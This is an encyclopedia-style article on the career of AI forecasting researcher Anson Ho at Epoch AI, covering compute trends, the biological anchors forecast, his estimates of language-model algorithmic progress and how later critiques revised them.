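# Anson Ho: career and research at Epoch AI

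## From physics to the founding of Epoch, up to the end of 2022

Anson Ho is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that gathers data on artificial intelligence, measures how fast it is advancing and forecasts where it is heading. He co-founded the organisation with six others in 2022. His best-known work is a 2024 estimate of how quickly the algorithms behind language models improve. Publication databases sometimes merge his entry with those of other people of the same name, including the economist Anson T. Y. Ho.

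Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* divides the organisation's research into the drivers of AI progress, the progress itself and its effects on the economy and society. Epoch AI keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, runs its own tests of new models, and built FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Ho's Epoch AI staff page, *Anson Ho*, lists his interest as a more rigorous understanding of future AI and its effects on society.

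Much of that work uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a brain. PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Forecasters like compute because they can count it, whereas data and algorithms have no common unit. They hoped to use it to predict transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be as large as that of the industrial revolution. This definition is based on effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind.

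### A physics degree and a small grant

Ho earned a BSc in physics at the University of St Andrews before joining Epoch AI, according to its launch announcement. The earliest record of his involvement in AI forecasting is a grant from the second half of 2021, when the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, paid him $4,800 for a three-month project on the speed of AI takeoff. It was one of the smaller awards in a round that gave about $2.1 million to 34 grantees. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues described each grant in *December 2021*.

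"Takeoff" is the period in which AI starts to speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* introduces the idea with a programming assistant that does 1% of the work of building the next AI system. Later systems might do 5%, then 50%, then all of it, and they would work faster than people and in far greater numbers. Researchers disagree about whether this would be a gradual acceleration over years or an abrupt jump. Ho's project was to study the speed and continuity of takeoff.

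Adam Gleave, who evaluated the application for the fund, thought earlier work on the question was shallow. He described Ho as "new to AI strategy research" but noted his first-class degree and some self-study, including a course on the safety of artificial general intelligence run by EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group. Ho was to work with Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Online profiles of Ho list research on takeoff speeds at Stanford separately, but this is probably the same project.

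The profiles also list a fellowship at PIBBSS, a programme that pairs people from fields such as physics, biology and philosophy with mentors in AI safety. Its first summer fellowship ran from mid-June to early September 2022, which would have overlapped with Epoch's first months, but Ho's place in it is unconfirmed. He does not seem to have explained in any interview why he moved from physics to AI forecasting.

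### From a volunteer database to an organisation

Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models because they thought the subject had too much hype and too little measurement. Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish researcher with a background in mathematics and computer science, was the group's central figure. In a TIME profile, *The Epoch AI Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, Henshall (2024) presents Sevilla's mission as bringing "data-driven rigor" to predictions about AI.

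The volunteers' first major result was *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Ho and three colleagues released early in 2022. The team listed more than a hundred notable machine-learning systems, going back to the 1950s, and worked out the training compute of each. Developers seldom published that number, so the team estimated it, either by counting the operations implied by a model's design and training data or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. They then plotted the totals against release dates and fitted exponential trends.

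"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" found that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, about as fast as chips were improving. Once deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) took hold, the doubling time fell to about six months, which raised annual growth from about 1.5-fold to fourfold. The third era began in late 2015, when a separate line of very large models appeared, mostly from big companies, with ten to a hundred times the compute of other systems of their day.

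Any single estimate in such a dataset can be off by a large factor, and deciding which systems count as notable takes judgement. The change of pace around 2010 is robust to such errors because the data span many powers of ten. The third era is less certain because it depends on a small number of models and on where one draws the line between large and ordinary ones. The Economist, the OECD and Our World in Data featured the paper, and Epoch AI still counts it as its most cited paper in *What is Epoch*.

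After that success the group turned the project into an organisation. Epoch dates its founding to April 2022 and announced itself publicly in June. The seven founders were Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Ho. Epoch has since updated the biographies on the announcement page, so they do not establish Ho's original title. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, acted as fiscal sponsor, giving the new group a legal and financial home. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, supplied $1.96 million. By the time Epoch appealed for more money for the two years from October 2023, it had 13 staff, several of them part-time.

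Epoch announced at its launch that it would measure past trends in machine learning, as the compute paper had done, and use them as inputs to quantitative models of when advanced AI might arrive. Ho's first pieces under his own name were part of this modeling work, and they began with models that other people had built.

### The biological anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report of more than 200 pages called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. People working on AI governance were already relying on its results, but Ho suspected that few of them had read it through or knew what it assumed. In May 2022 he wrote an explainer, *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"*, which Epoch AI published. It summarizes the argument in a set of diagrams with a short commentary.

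Cotra's model estimates the year when some AI project could first afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single model that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did if people ran many copies of it. This is narrower than estimating when transformative AI will arrive, because it covers only one route, training one enormous model. Ho argues that the estimate still provides a soft upper bound on the arrival date, because training a giant model is a brute-force approach and cleverer routes might get there sooner.

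He also gives three reasons for basing the forecast on compute. Several algorithms that made deep learning successful were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them. Compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. And scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and amount of training data, suggested that more compute improves models predictably.

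The model then estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and when someone will be able to afford that much.

Nobody has trained such a model, so the first question can't be answered directly. Cotra treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asks how much computation went into "training" it. Because "training" a brain can mean different things, she uses six hypotheses, called the biological anchors, and weights each by how plausible she finds it.

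| Anchor | What it assumes | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback on tasks of up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes from 17 minutes to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
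| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes from 12 days to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra keeps the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors count computation directly. For evolution, Cotra assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode worm, then multiplies by the length of time neurons have existed. The total is about 17 orders of magnitude above PaLM's training compute. The lifetime anchor starts from a figure near 10²⁷, which is much too low in Ho's account. Human inventions are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. A threshold that low would also imply that a training run the size of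 the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, was quite likely to produce transformative AI, but AlphaStar's run did not.

The neural network anchors take more steps. They start from the brain's processing rate and assume that a transformative model would need a similar one. Cotra measures this in FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second; for a language model that is about three or four words of text. From the processing rate she derives a number of parameters, using the ratio typical of existing neural networks, and from the number of parameters a scaling law gives the number of training examples. The total is then

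training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle term, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much data a model must process before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, it might be the length of the sentence. For a skill that pays off only after years, such as running a company, it could be enormous. Its true value is unknown, and the three neural network anchors cover a range from one subjective second to a billion. Each thousandfold increase raises the compute requirement about three hundredfold. Cotra names it as her largest source of uncertainty.

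The genome anchor uses the same method with far fewer parameters and a long horizon, on the reasoning that evolution rarely gets feedback on a genome. Present-day networks look nothing like genomes, which counted against the hypothesis.

Cotra answers the second question by extrapolating three trends. She assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor, and that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen a millionfold. She also assumes that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the richest country's GDP, a cap she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

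A rough calculation puts the answer around mid-century. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years, the three trends together double affordable compute 1.3 times a year. The midpoint of Cotra's weights lies in the medium-horizon anchor, near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is about ten billion times the compute used to train PaLM in 2022. Closing that gap takes 33 doublings, or about 25 years, until the late 2040s. Cotra's full calculation, with a wide spread around each anchor, puts the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

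The same calculation shows how much the date depends on the growth rates. Making the horizon a thousand times longer delays the date by only about six years, because exponential growth quickly makes up for large factors. Faster algorithmic progress has a similarly large effect, moving the date about five years earlier if efficiency doubles every 16 months rather than every two to three years, as Cotra assumed. Her assumption was cautious, because her main evidence, the 44-fold gain, implies the faster rate. That gain was measured in image recognition, and no comparable measurement existed for language models. Ho's 2024 estimate was meant to fill that gap.

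Ho called the report one of the first serious attempts at a concrete framework for forecasting transformative AI. But he questioned whether compute would still be the main bottleneck a decade later, and whether facts about brains and evolution are any use in estimating how much compute it takes to train a machine. On the second question, he referred readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk who had criticized such forecasts as a trick that never works, and to a reply by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. The model also leaves out new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing, and outside events that might slow AI development.

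Ho's most concrete warning about Cotra's forecast came from Epoch's own data. OpenAI had claimed in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch's work on compute trends found much slower growth, and some evidence that OpenAI's trend had already begun to break down when the company published it. Cotra's forecast runs to 2100 but relies on trends that may not last more than a few years, so Ho thought readers should treat it with caution.

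Cotra herself expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could get in the way. She expected it to understate the chance in the long term, because researchers would probably have found approaches other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Astral Codex Ten mentions an update that brought the estimate forward to about 2040. Ho also reassessed the model a few years later.

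His companion piece, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, covered a model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, also an adviser to Epoch. Davidson's method uses no evidence about brains and almost nothing known about how AI works. It treats each year of research, or each increase in researchers or compute, as another attempt at a goal of unknown difficulty, and estimates the probability that the next attempt will succeed given that all earlier ones failed. The estimate depends heavily on beliefs held before the first attempt, but it gives a baseline for judging more detailed forecasts such as Cotra's.

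### Whether the data would last

*Will we run out of data?*, published in October 2022, examined whether data, rather than compute, might be the main bottleneck. Villalobos led the study, and Ho was one of its six authors. The team projected the size of future training datasets in two ways, by extending the historical growth rate and by calculating how much data would make the best use of expected compute budgets. They then compared these projections with an estimate of all the text and images that people would produce. They concluded that high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, would probably run out before 2026, while lower-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050 and images until between 2030 and 2060.

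The early date depended on a sharp distinction between good text and ordinary web text, which weakened as developers learned to filter web pages until they trained models about as well as curated sources did. In 2024 the same six people published a revised version, with Ho now as second author. They dropped the distinction and estimated that models would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

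## Measuring algorithmic progress, 2023 to 2024

In March 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and seven colleagues published *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which provided the language-model measurement that Cotra's forecast had lacked. They estimated that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a fall they call algorithmic progress. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason step by step.

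Ho and Tamay Besiroglu were joint first authors. Their co-authors were Ege Erdil, David Owen, Robi Rahman and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch; Neil Thompson and Zifan Carl Guo of MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies progress in computing; and David Atkinson of Epoch and Northeastern University. Ho called the result "crucial for understanding both historical and future progress in language models" in a news item from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

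### A method from computer vision

The image-recognition figure that Cotra had relied on came from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much compute newer designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, and found that the requirement had halved every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that such estimates depend heavily on the target accuracy. Early designs can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so newer algorithms look only modestly better. Early designs might never reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the improvement is attributed to newer algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and less than one month for 88%.

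Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting one statistical formula to the published results of more than a hundred image classifiers. The formula relates accuracy to training compute, the number of training images and the publication date. They used the date as a proxy for algorithms, so if a newer classifier beat an older one that had the same compute and data, they attributed the difference to algorithmic progress. They estimated that compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too little data to estimate a changing one, and they warned readers not to conclude that the pace had been constant. The language-model study used the same approach and also assumed a constant rate.

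### The scaling law and effective compute

Ho and his co-authors started from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is not fully predictable. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of them. D is the number of tokens in the training data, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each shrinks. Because the terms add, extra parameters do not reduce the loss from finite data. With the α of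 0.068 that the team later estimated, doubling the parameters reduces A/N^α by less than 5%.

The law has no place for better algorithms. The team therefore replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

A model with a billion parameters then performs like an older model with more than a billion, and the fit to the data determines the growth rates a and b. Training a model takes about 6ND operations, so effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained, grows through better algorithms at the sum of the two rates. Its doubling time is

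T = ln 2 / (a + b)

and this is also the time in which the compute needed for a fixed loss halves. The team's central estimates imply that a is about 0.06 a year and b about 0.90. Dividing ln 2 (0.693) by 0.96 gives 0.72 years, or 8.7 months, close to the published 8.4, which is the median over many repeated fits.

Almost all of the progress in this calculation comes through the data term, but the split is unreliable. When the team refitted the formula to resampled versions of the dataset, a higher estimate for one term came with a lower estimate for the other. Neither yearly effect was statistically significant alone, but their sum was positive in about 95% of the fits. The data therefore support an overall rate much better than any particular split between the two terms.

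### The data and the choice of formula

The team gathered more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of its own. About 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023, had the date, parameter count, training dataset size and perplexity score required by the formula. Perplexity is e^L, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. The scores came from three standard text collections: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both built from Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. The team left out models that look up text in a database or learn from another model, since these probably scale differently. To keep a few papers from dominating, it used at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

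Progress can be added to a scaling law in many ways, so the team tried 15 forms of the equation, each with six strengths of a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, for a total of about 90 specifications. It compared them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the formula to every model but one, predicts the one left out, and repeats this for each model. The preferred form gives each benchmark its own A and B but uses the same exponents and rate of progress for all three. Its predictions explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Another form did very slightly better, but it needed two more parameters and produced a separate rate for each benchmark. The preferred form also drops E, which the team could not estimate precisely from the data.

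Forms with no progress over time had about 30% more prediction error, which is good evidence that newer models had improved for reasons besides scale. The team also tested whether progress came through the exponents alone, which would mean newer algorithms bring larger savings at larger scales. That form predicted about as badly as the ones with no progress, and the team judged the effect negligible. However, the dataset was poorly suited to detecting it. About 80% of the models with known training compute had used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, while the largest models of 2024 used around 10²⁵.

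### How fast compute requirements fell

In the preferred specification, the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This estimated rate reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 2.7 a year, and the ends of the interval correspond to factors of 1.8 and 6.3. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware performance every two years, corresponds to a factor of 1.4 a year. The central estimate was roughly three to four times as fast as the rate Cotra had assumed.

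Most of the team's checks changed the estimate very little. Restoring E gave 8.8 months, allowing for differences in vocabulary size gave 8.0, and modelling the similarity between results from the same paper gave 8.1. The estimate was more sensitive to the definition of training data. When the team counted repeated passes over the same text, the median ranged from 3.5 to 9.2 months, depending on how it discounted repetition and treated models whose number of passes was unknown. The team also used a cruder method, comparing the compute of older models with that of later models that matched them, which gave between 6 and 15 months. To look for a change of pace, it split the data at each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the split at 2017 showed a pronounced acceleration, and the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes.

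The team presented the paper as a poster at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in December 2024. Several numbers in the paper had changed by then.

| Estimate | March 2024 | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time, preferred specification | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) |
| Halving time, several specifications combined | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |
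| Compute-equivalent gain of the transformer | 7.2-fold (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6-fold (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) |
| Gain from following the Chinchilla law | 1.75-fold to 4-fold | 1.25-fold to 1.6-fold |

The abstract still gave a halving time of about eight months, but Ho and colleagues now put a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months around it. This corresponds to efficiency gains of anywhere from less than twofold to more than fiftyfold a year. They said they doubted the very fast end but included it for transparency.

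### Compute against algorithms

The paper's best-known illustration covers 2014 to 2023. The team calculated that better algorithms improved performance over those years as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. The preferred estimate, a halving time of 8.4 months, gives only about 7,400 over exactly nine years (2^12.9). The team explained in a caption that it had used the combined estimate from several specifications. That estimate was 7.8 months in the March version, which gives about 14,700, and 7.5 months in the NeurIPS version, which gives about 22,000 (2^14.4). The illustration therefore fits the later estimate, even though it already appeared in March. Shortening the halving time by less than a month triples the total, which is a good reason to quote the annual rate instead.

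The team compared the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain with a roughly millionfold increase in physical compute, based on the six-month doubling time from Epoch's earlier work on compute trends. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, about 58% of that increase comes from physical compute. This share is more robust than the totals, because comparing doubling times of six months for physical compute and 8.4 months for algorithms also gives 58%.

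Ho and his colleagues were wary of the extrapolation. They had found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Some old techniques stop helping as models grow, and some new ones bring little benefit to small models. They therefore did not think a tiny model could match a giant one, even with every modern technique applied to it.

They also divided the gains between scaling and algorithms in a second way, using Shapley values, a method from game theory that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for images. The method starts with an old model and swaps in a new model's parameters, data and publication date one at a time, records how much each swap improves the predicted performance, and averages over every possible order. Scaling accounted for 60 to 95% of the gains and algorithms for 5 to 40%. The algorithmic share was 41% between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, 19% between the 2012 network and GPT-3,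 and 5% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2, released a year later. They attributed this decline to faster growth in compute. If innovation had slowed, their before-and-after comparison should have shown a drop in pace after 2018, and it did not.

The transformer was the one innovation large enough to measure separately. Google researchers introduced this neural-network design in 2017, and it underlies most of the large language models that followed. The team expressed its value as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an innovation's benefit. They added a term to the formula that lowers the loss of the 103 transformers in the data relative to the 127 other models. The reduction was only 4.6%, but loss falls so slowly with scale that matching it would take 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At 8.4 months per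 doubling, that equals about two years of algorithmic progress. The benefit may be larger for long texts, which transformers handle better than their predecessors, and the team did not control for text length.

### The limitations the authors stated

Some limitations come from the historical record. Data before 2017 are sparse, and many papers left out basic details such as parameter counts. Researchers also tended to adopt better algorithms and larger models at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. A statistical fit can estimate average progress over many years, but it gives little information about a single year or, in most cases, a single invention. The authors recommended experiments for these narrower estimates.

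Test conditions also changed. The team estimated that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Cleaning up the formatting of the WikiText test data had once lowered it by about as much, and splitting words into smaller pieces had lowered it by around 30% in an older network. The team argued that such changes would mostly add noise or appear as one-time jumps, so they could not explain a 10% gain every year. The effect of longer context, which lets a model use more of the preceding text, is harder to dismiss. They roughly estimated that it may have reduced loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They were inclined to count at least part of this as algorithmic progress, since better algorithms made long contexts practical.

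The formula also does not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. If developers train on cleaner text and need less of it, the formula counts the saving as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, its current overview of the subject, lists data quality and training techniques alongside algorithms as sources of these savings. The formula was derived from one family of transformers, and the team applied it to older networks that may scale differently. From 2025, critics focused on the role of data and whether the savings depend on scale.

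The authors did not forecast future progress, which could slow once researchers have made the easy discoveries or speed up as more money and people enter the field.

### The limits of chips and the returns to research

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the physical limit on the energy efficiency of conventional computer chips. Ho and his co-authors added up the minimum energy needed to switch the transistors in one operation and to charge the wires between them, and found that leakage current was small enough to ignore. They then sampled plausible values for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation. They estimated a limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five either way. Adjusted for numerical precision, that is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's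 H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it had for graphics chips, the limit is about two decades away. The limit matters for AI because computation can't cost less than the electricity it uses. They estimated that an H100 costs about $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if chips became free, a 200-fold gain in efficiency would then make computation only about 2,000 times cheaper at constant electricity prices, far short of the millionfold fall that Cotra's model allowed. The limit applies only to conventional digital designs and not, for example, to optical or reversible computing, which could avoid some of these energy losses.

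Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, turned to the question of how much progress additional research buys. Economists often use an equation from Charles Jones:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−β) × (research effort)^λ

Here β, which is unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as a field advances, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the return to research. If research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, as it might once software does the research, an r above 1 means that growth keeps accelerating. The authors compared four ways of estimating r. The simplest divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, and gives 2.4 for the chess program Stockfish. Fitting the full equation with random variation gives 0.825, with a standard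 error of 0.15, so the choice of method determines whether the estimate is above or below 1. For computer vision, they combined a single long-run growth figure with broad prior assumptions and got 1.44, with a 90% range from 0.82 to 2.42. Data for the whole US economy gave only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity at all. The authors added that it is hard to reduce software efficiency to one number, because an innovation may save more compute in large applications than in small ones. The language-model study had made that simplification two months earlier.

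Ho's closest collaborators in this period were Besiroglu and Erdil, who co-wrote all three papers, two of them with Ho alone. Besiroglu, a fellow founder of Epoch who also worked at MIT FutureTech, shared first authorship of the language-model study and was its corresponding author. He and Erdil had developed the method that the study adapted. Erdil was first author of the paper on idea production. Ho, Besiroglu and Erdil later worked on GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation.

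## How critics changed the estimate, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 the estimate from the 2024 paper had become the standard figure for algorithmic progress in language models. Two criticisms of it appeared that year, one statistical and one experimental. Ho answered both in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, whose posts do not necessarily represent Epoch's views. He now prefers the term "software progress", because better training data may account for much of the fall in compute requirements that he had credited to algorithms.

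### Unequal laboratories

In the 2024 formula, algorithms improve with the calendar date and nothing else, so all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that this could bias the result. Laboratories differ, and they probably choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small experiments. He showed the problem with a formula that includes only data:

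ln L = ln B − β ln D − c(Y − Y₀) − βε

L is the loss, D the amount of training data and Y the date. β measures how much extra data helps, c is the average yearly improvement, and ε is how far a laboratory's algorithms are ahead of or behind the average for that date. The rate of progress is c/β. Nobody can observe ε, so if it varies with D, the estimate of β includes some of its effect. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best algorithms, the estimate of β is too high and the fit understates progress. But a laboratory with better algorithms might settle for a modest dataset because it is already ahead, and the fit would then overstate progress.

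Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper. When true progress was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithm quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. He warned against taking the exact figures seriously, since they depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

One comparison suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho's team had estimated about 0.04. Dividing by a β nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill called this a first-pass estimate because the two values could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. If he is right, the halving time is more than six years rather than 8.4 months, and efficiency improves by only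 about 12% a year.

Ho conceded that his assumption was "clearly false" and that growth could be as much as nine times slower. He called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but did not offer a corrected figure. Whitfill had also found a bug in the paper's code, but Ho reported that it had changed the numbers little. Ho kept the central estimate of about threefold a year but gave it a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, calculated with updated data. The NeurIPS version had given almost the same range, but as a 90% interval.

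### The experiments at MIT

The other criticism came from work at MIT FutureTech supervised by Neil Thompson, a co-author of the 2024 paper. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring what individual innovations contributed. They began with ablations, removing or replacing one innovation at a time in a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The innovations included newer optimizers (the rules that adjust a model's parameters) and newer ways of representing word order.

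Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gives 21.7, but all the changes together made the modern transformer only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer. Adding published estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total to about 76 and left a factor of 290 unexplained.

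Gundlach and his colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the loss fell faster for transformers as compute grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The switch to transformers is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its efficiency gain grows with training compute. But a modern transformer and one without the improvements made since 2017 scaled almost identically.

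They identified a second scale-dependent innovation by calculation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most extra compute into larger models. The Chinchilla law of 2022 implies that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The two approaches perform about the same at small scales, but their performance diverges at large ones.

In the current version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute budgets of 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year. Because the gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms, and the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total.

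Ho was responding to an earlier version with different figures. He reports that the transformer's advantage in that version grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain exceeded 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, which he gives as 2.23-fold a year. That total seemed to account for the whole 22,000-fold gain, but the current one is too small by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, better text splitting, many small innovations or errors in their own scaling exponents could account for the gap. The gap may be wider than they calculate, because their total covers 2012 to 2023 and the 22,000-fold figure covers only 2014 to 2023.

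Scale dependence also makes the measured rate depend on which algorithm is used as the baseline. If developers trained ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and invented nothing new, the models' efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stay at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, concluded in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the eight-month halving time was mostly an artifact of this effect. He guessed that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. This probably goes too far as a criticism of the 2024 fit. That fit included transformers of many dates and sizes, so it could in principle distinguish the effect of newer models from that of larger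 ones, though only poorly, as its authors had acknowledged.

Ho accepted that scale dependence explains an important part of the measured progress, and that his own method had assumed there was none. His main objection was that the experiments ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusion concerned 10²³, five orders of magnitude higher. Whether a gain depends on scale might itself change with scale. He had spoken with Gundlach and thought the team hadn't done larger runs because it lacked the compute. The paper's current version extrapolates nearly one order of magnitude less far. It also acknowledges that researchers know little about how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings could narrow the gap with transformers.

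### The case for better data

Ho thought the high estimates needed some explanation besides new algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in that time, and the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain so large a gain.

Ho took the argument for data mainly from Beren Millidge, who had pointed out that developers moved from raw web text to filtered and often synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about. Developers also spend heavily on data, and Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Ho was most persuaded by the evidence from synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.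 Part of this apparent saving arises because researchers usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model.

Better data would also explain why capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent innovations cannot easily explain. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress, and Ho was not convinced that either explanation fit the numbers.

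### Newer estimates and a best guess of tenfold

Ho had by then produced a new estimate of his own with a different method. Old benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare models over long periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting 1,324 scores at once allows comparison between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers were co-authors. The method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses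 to rank new models.

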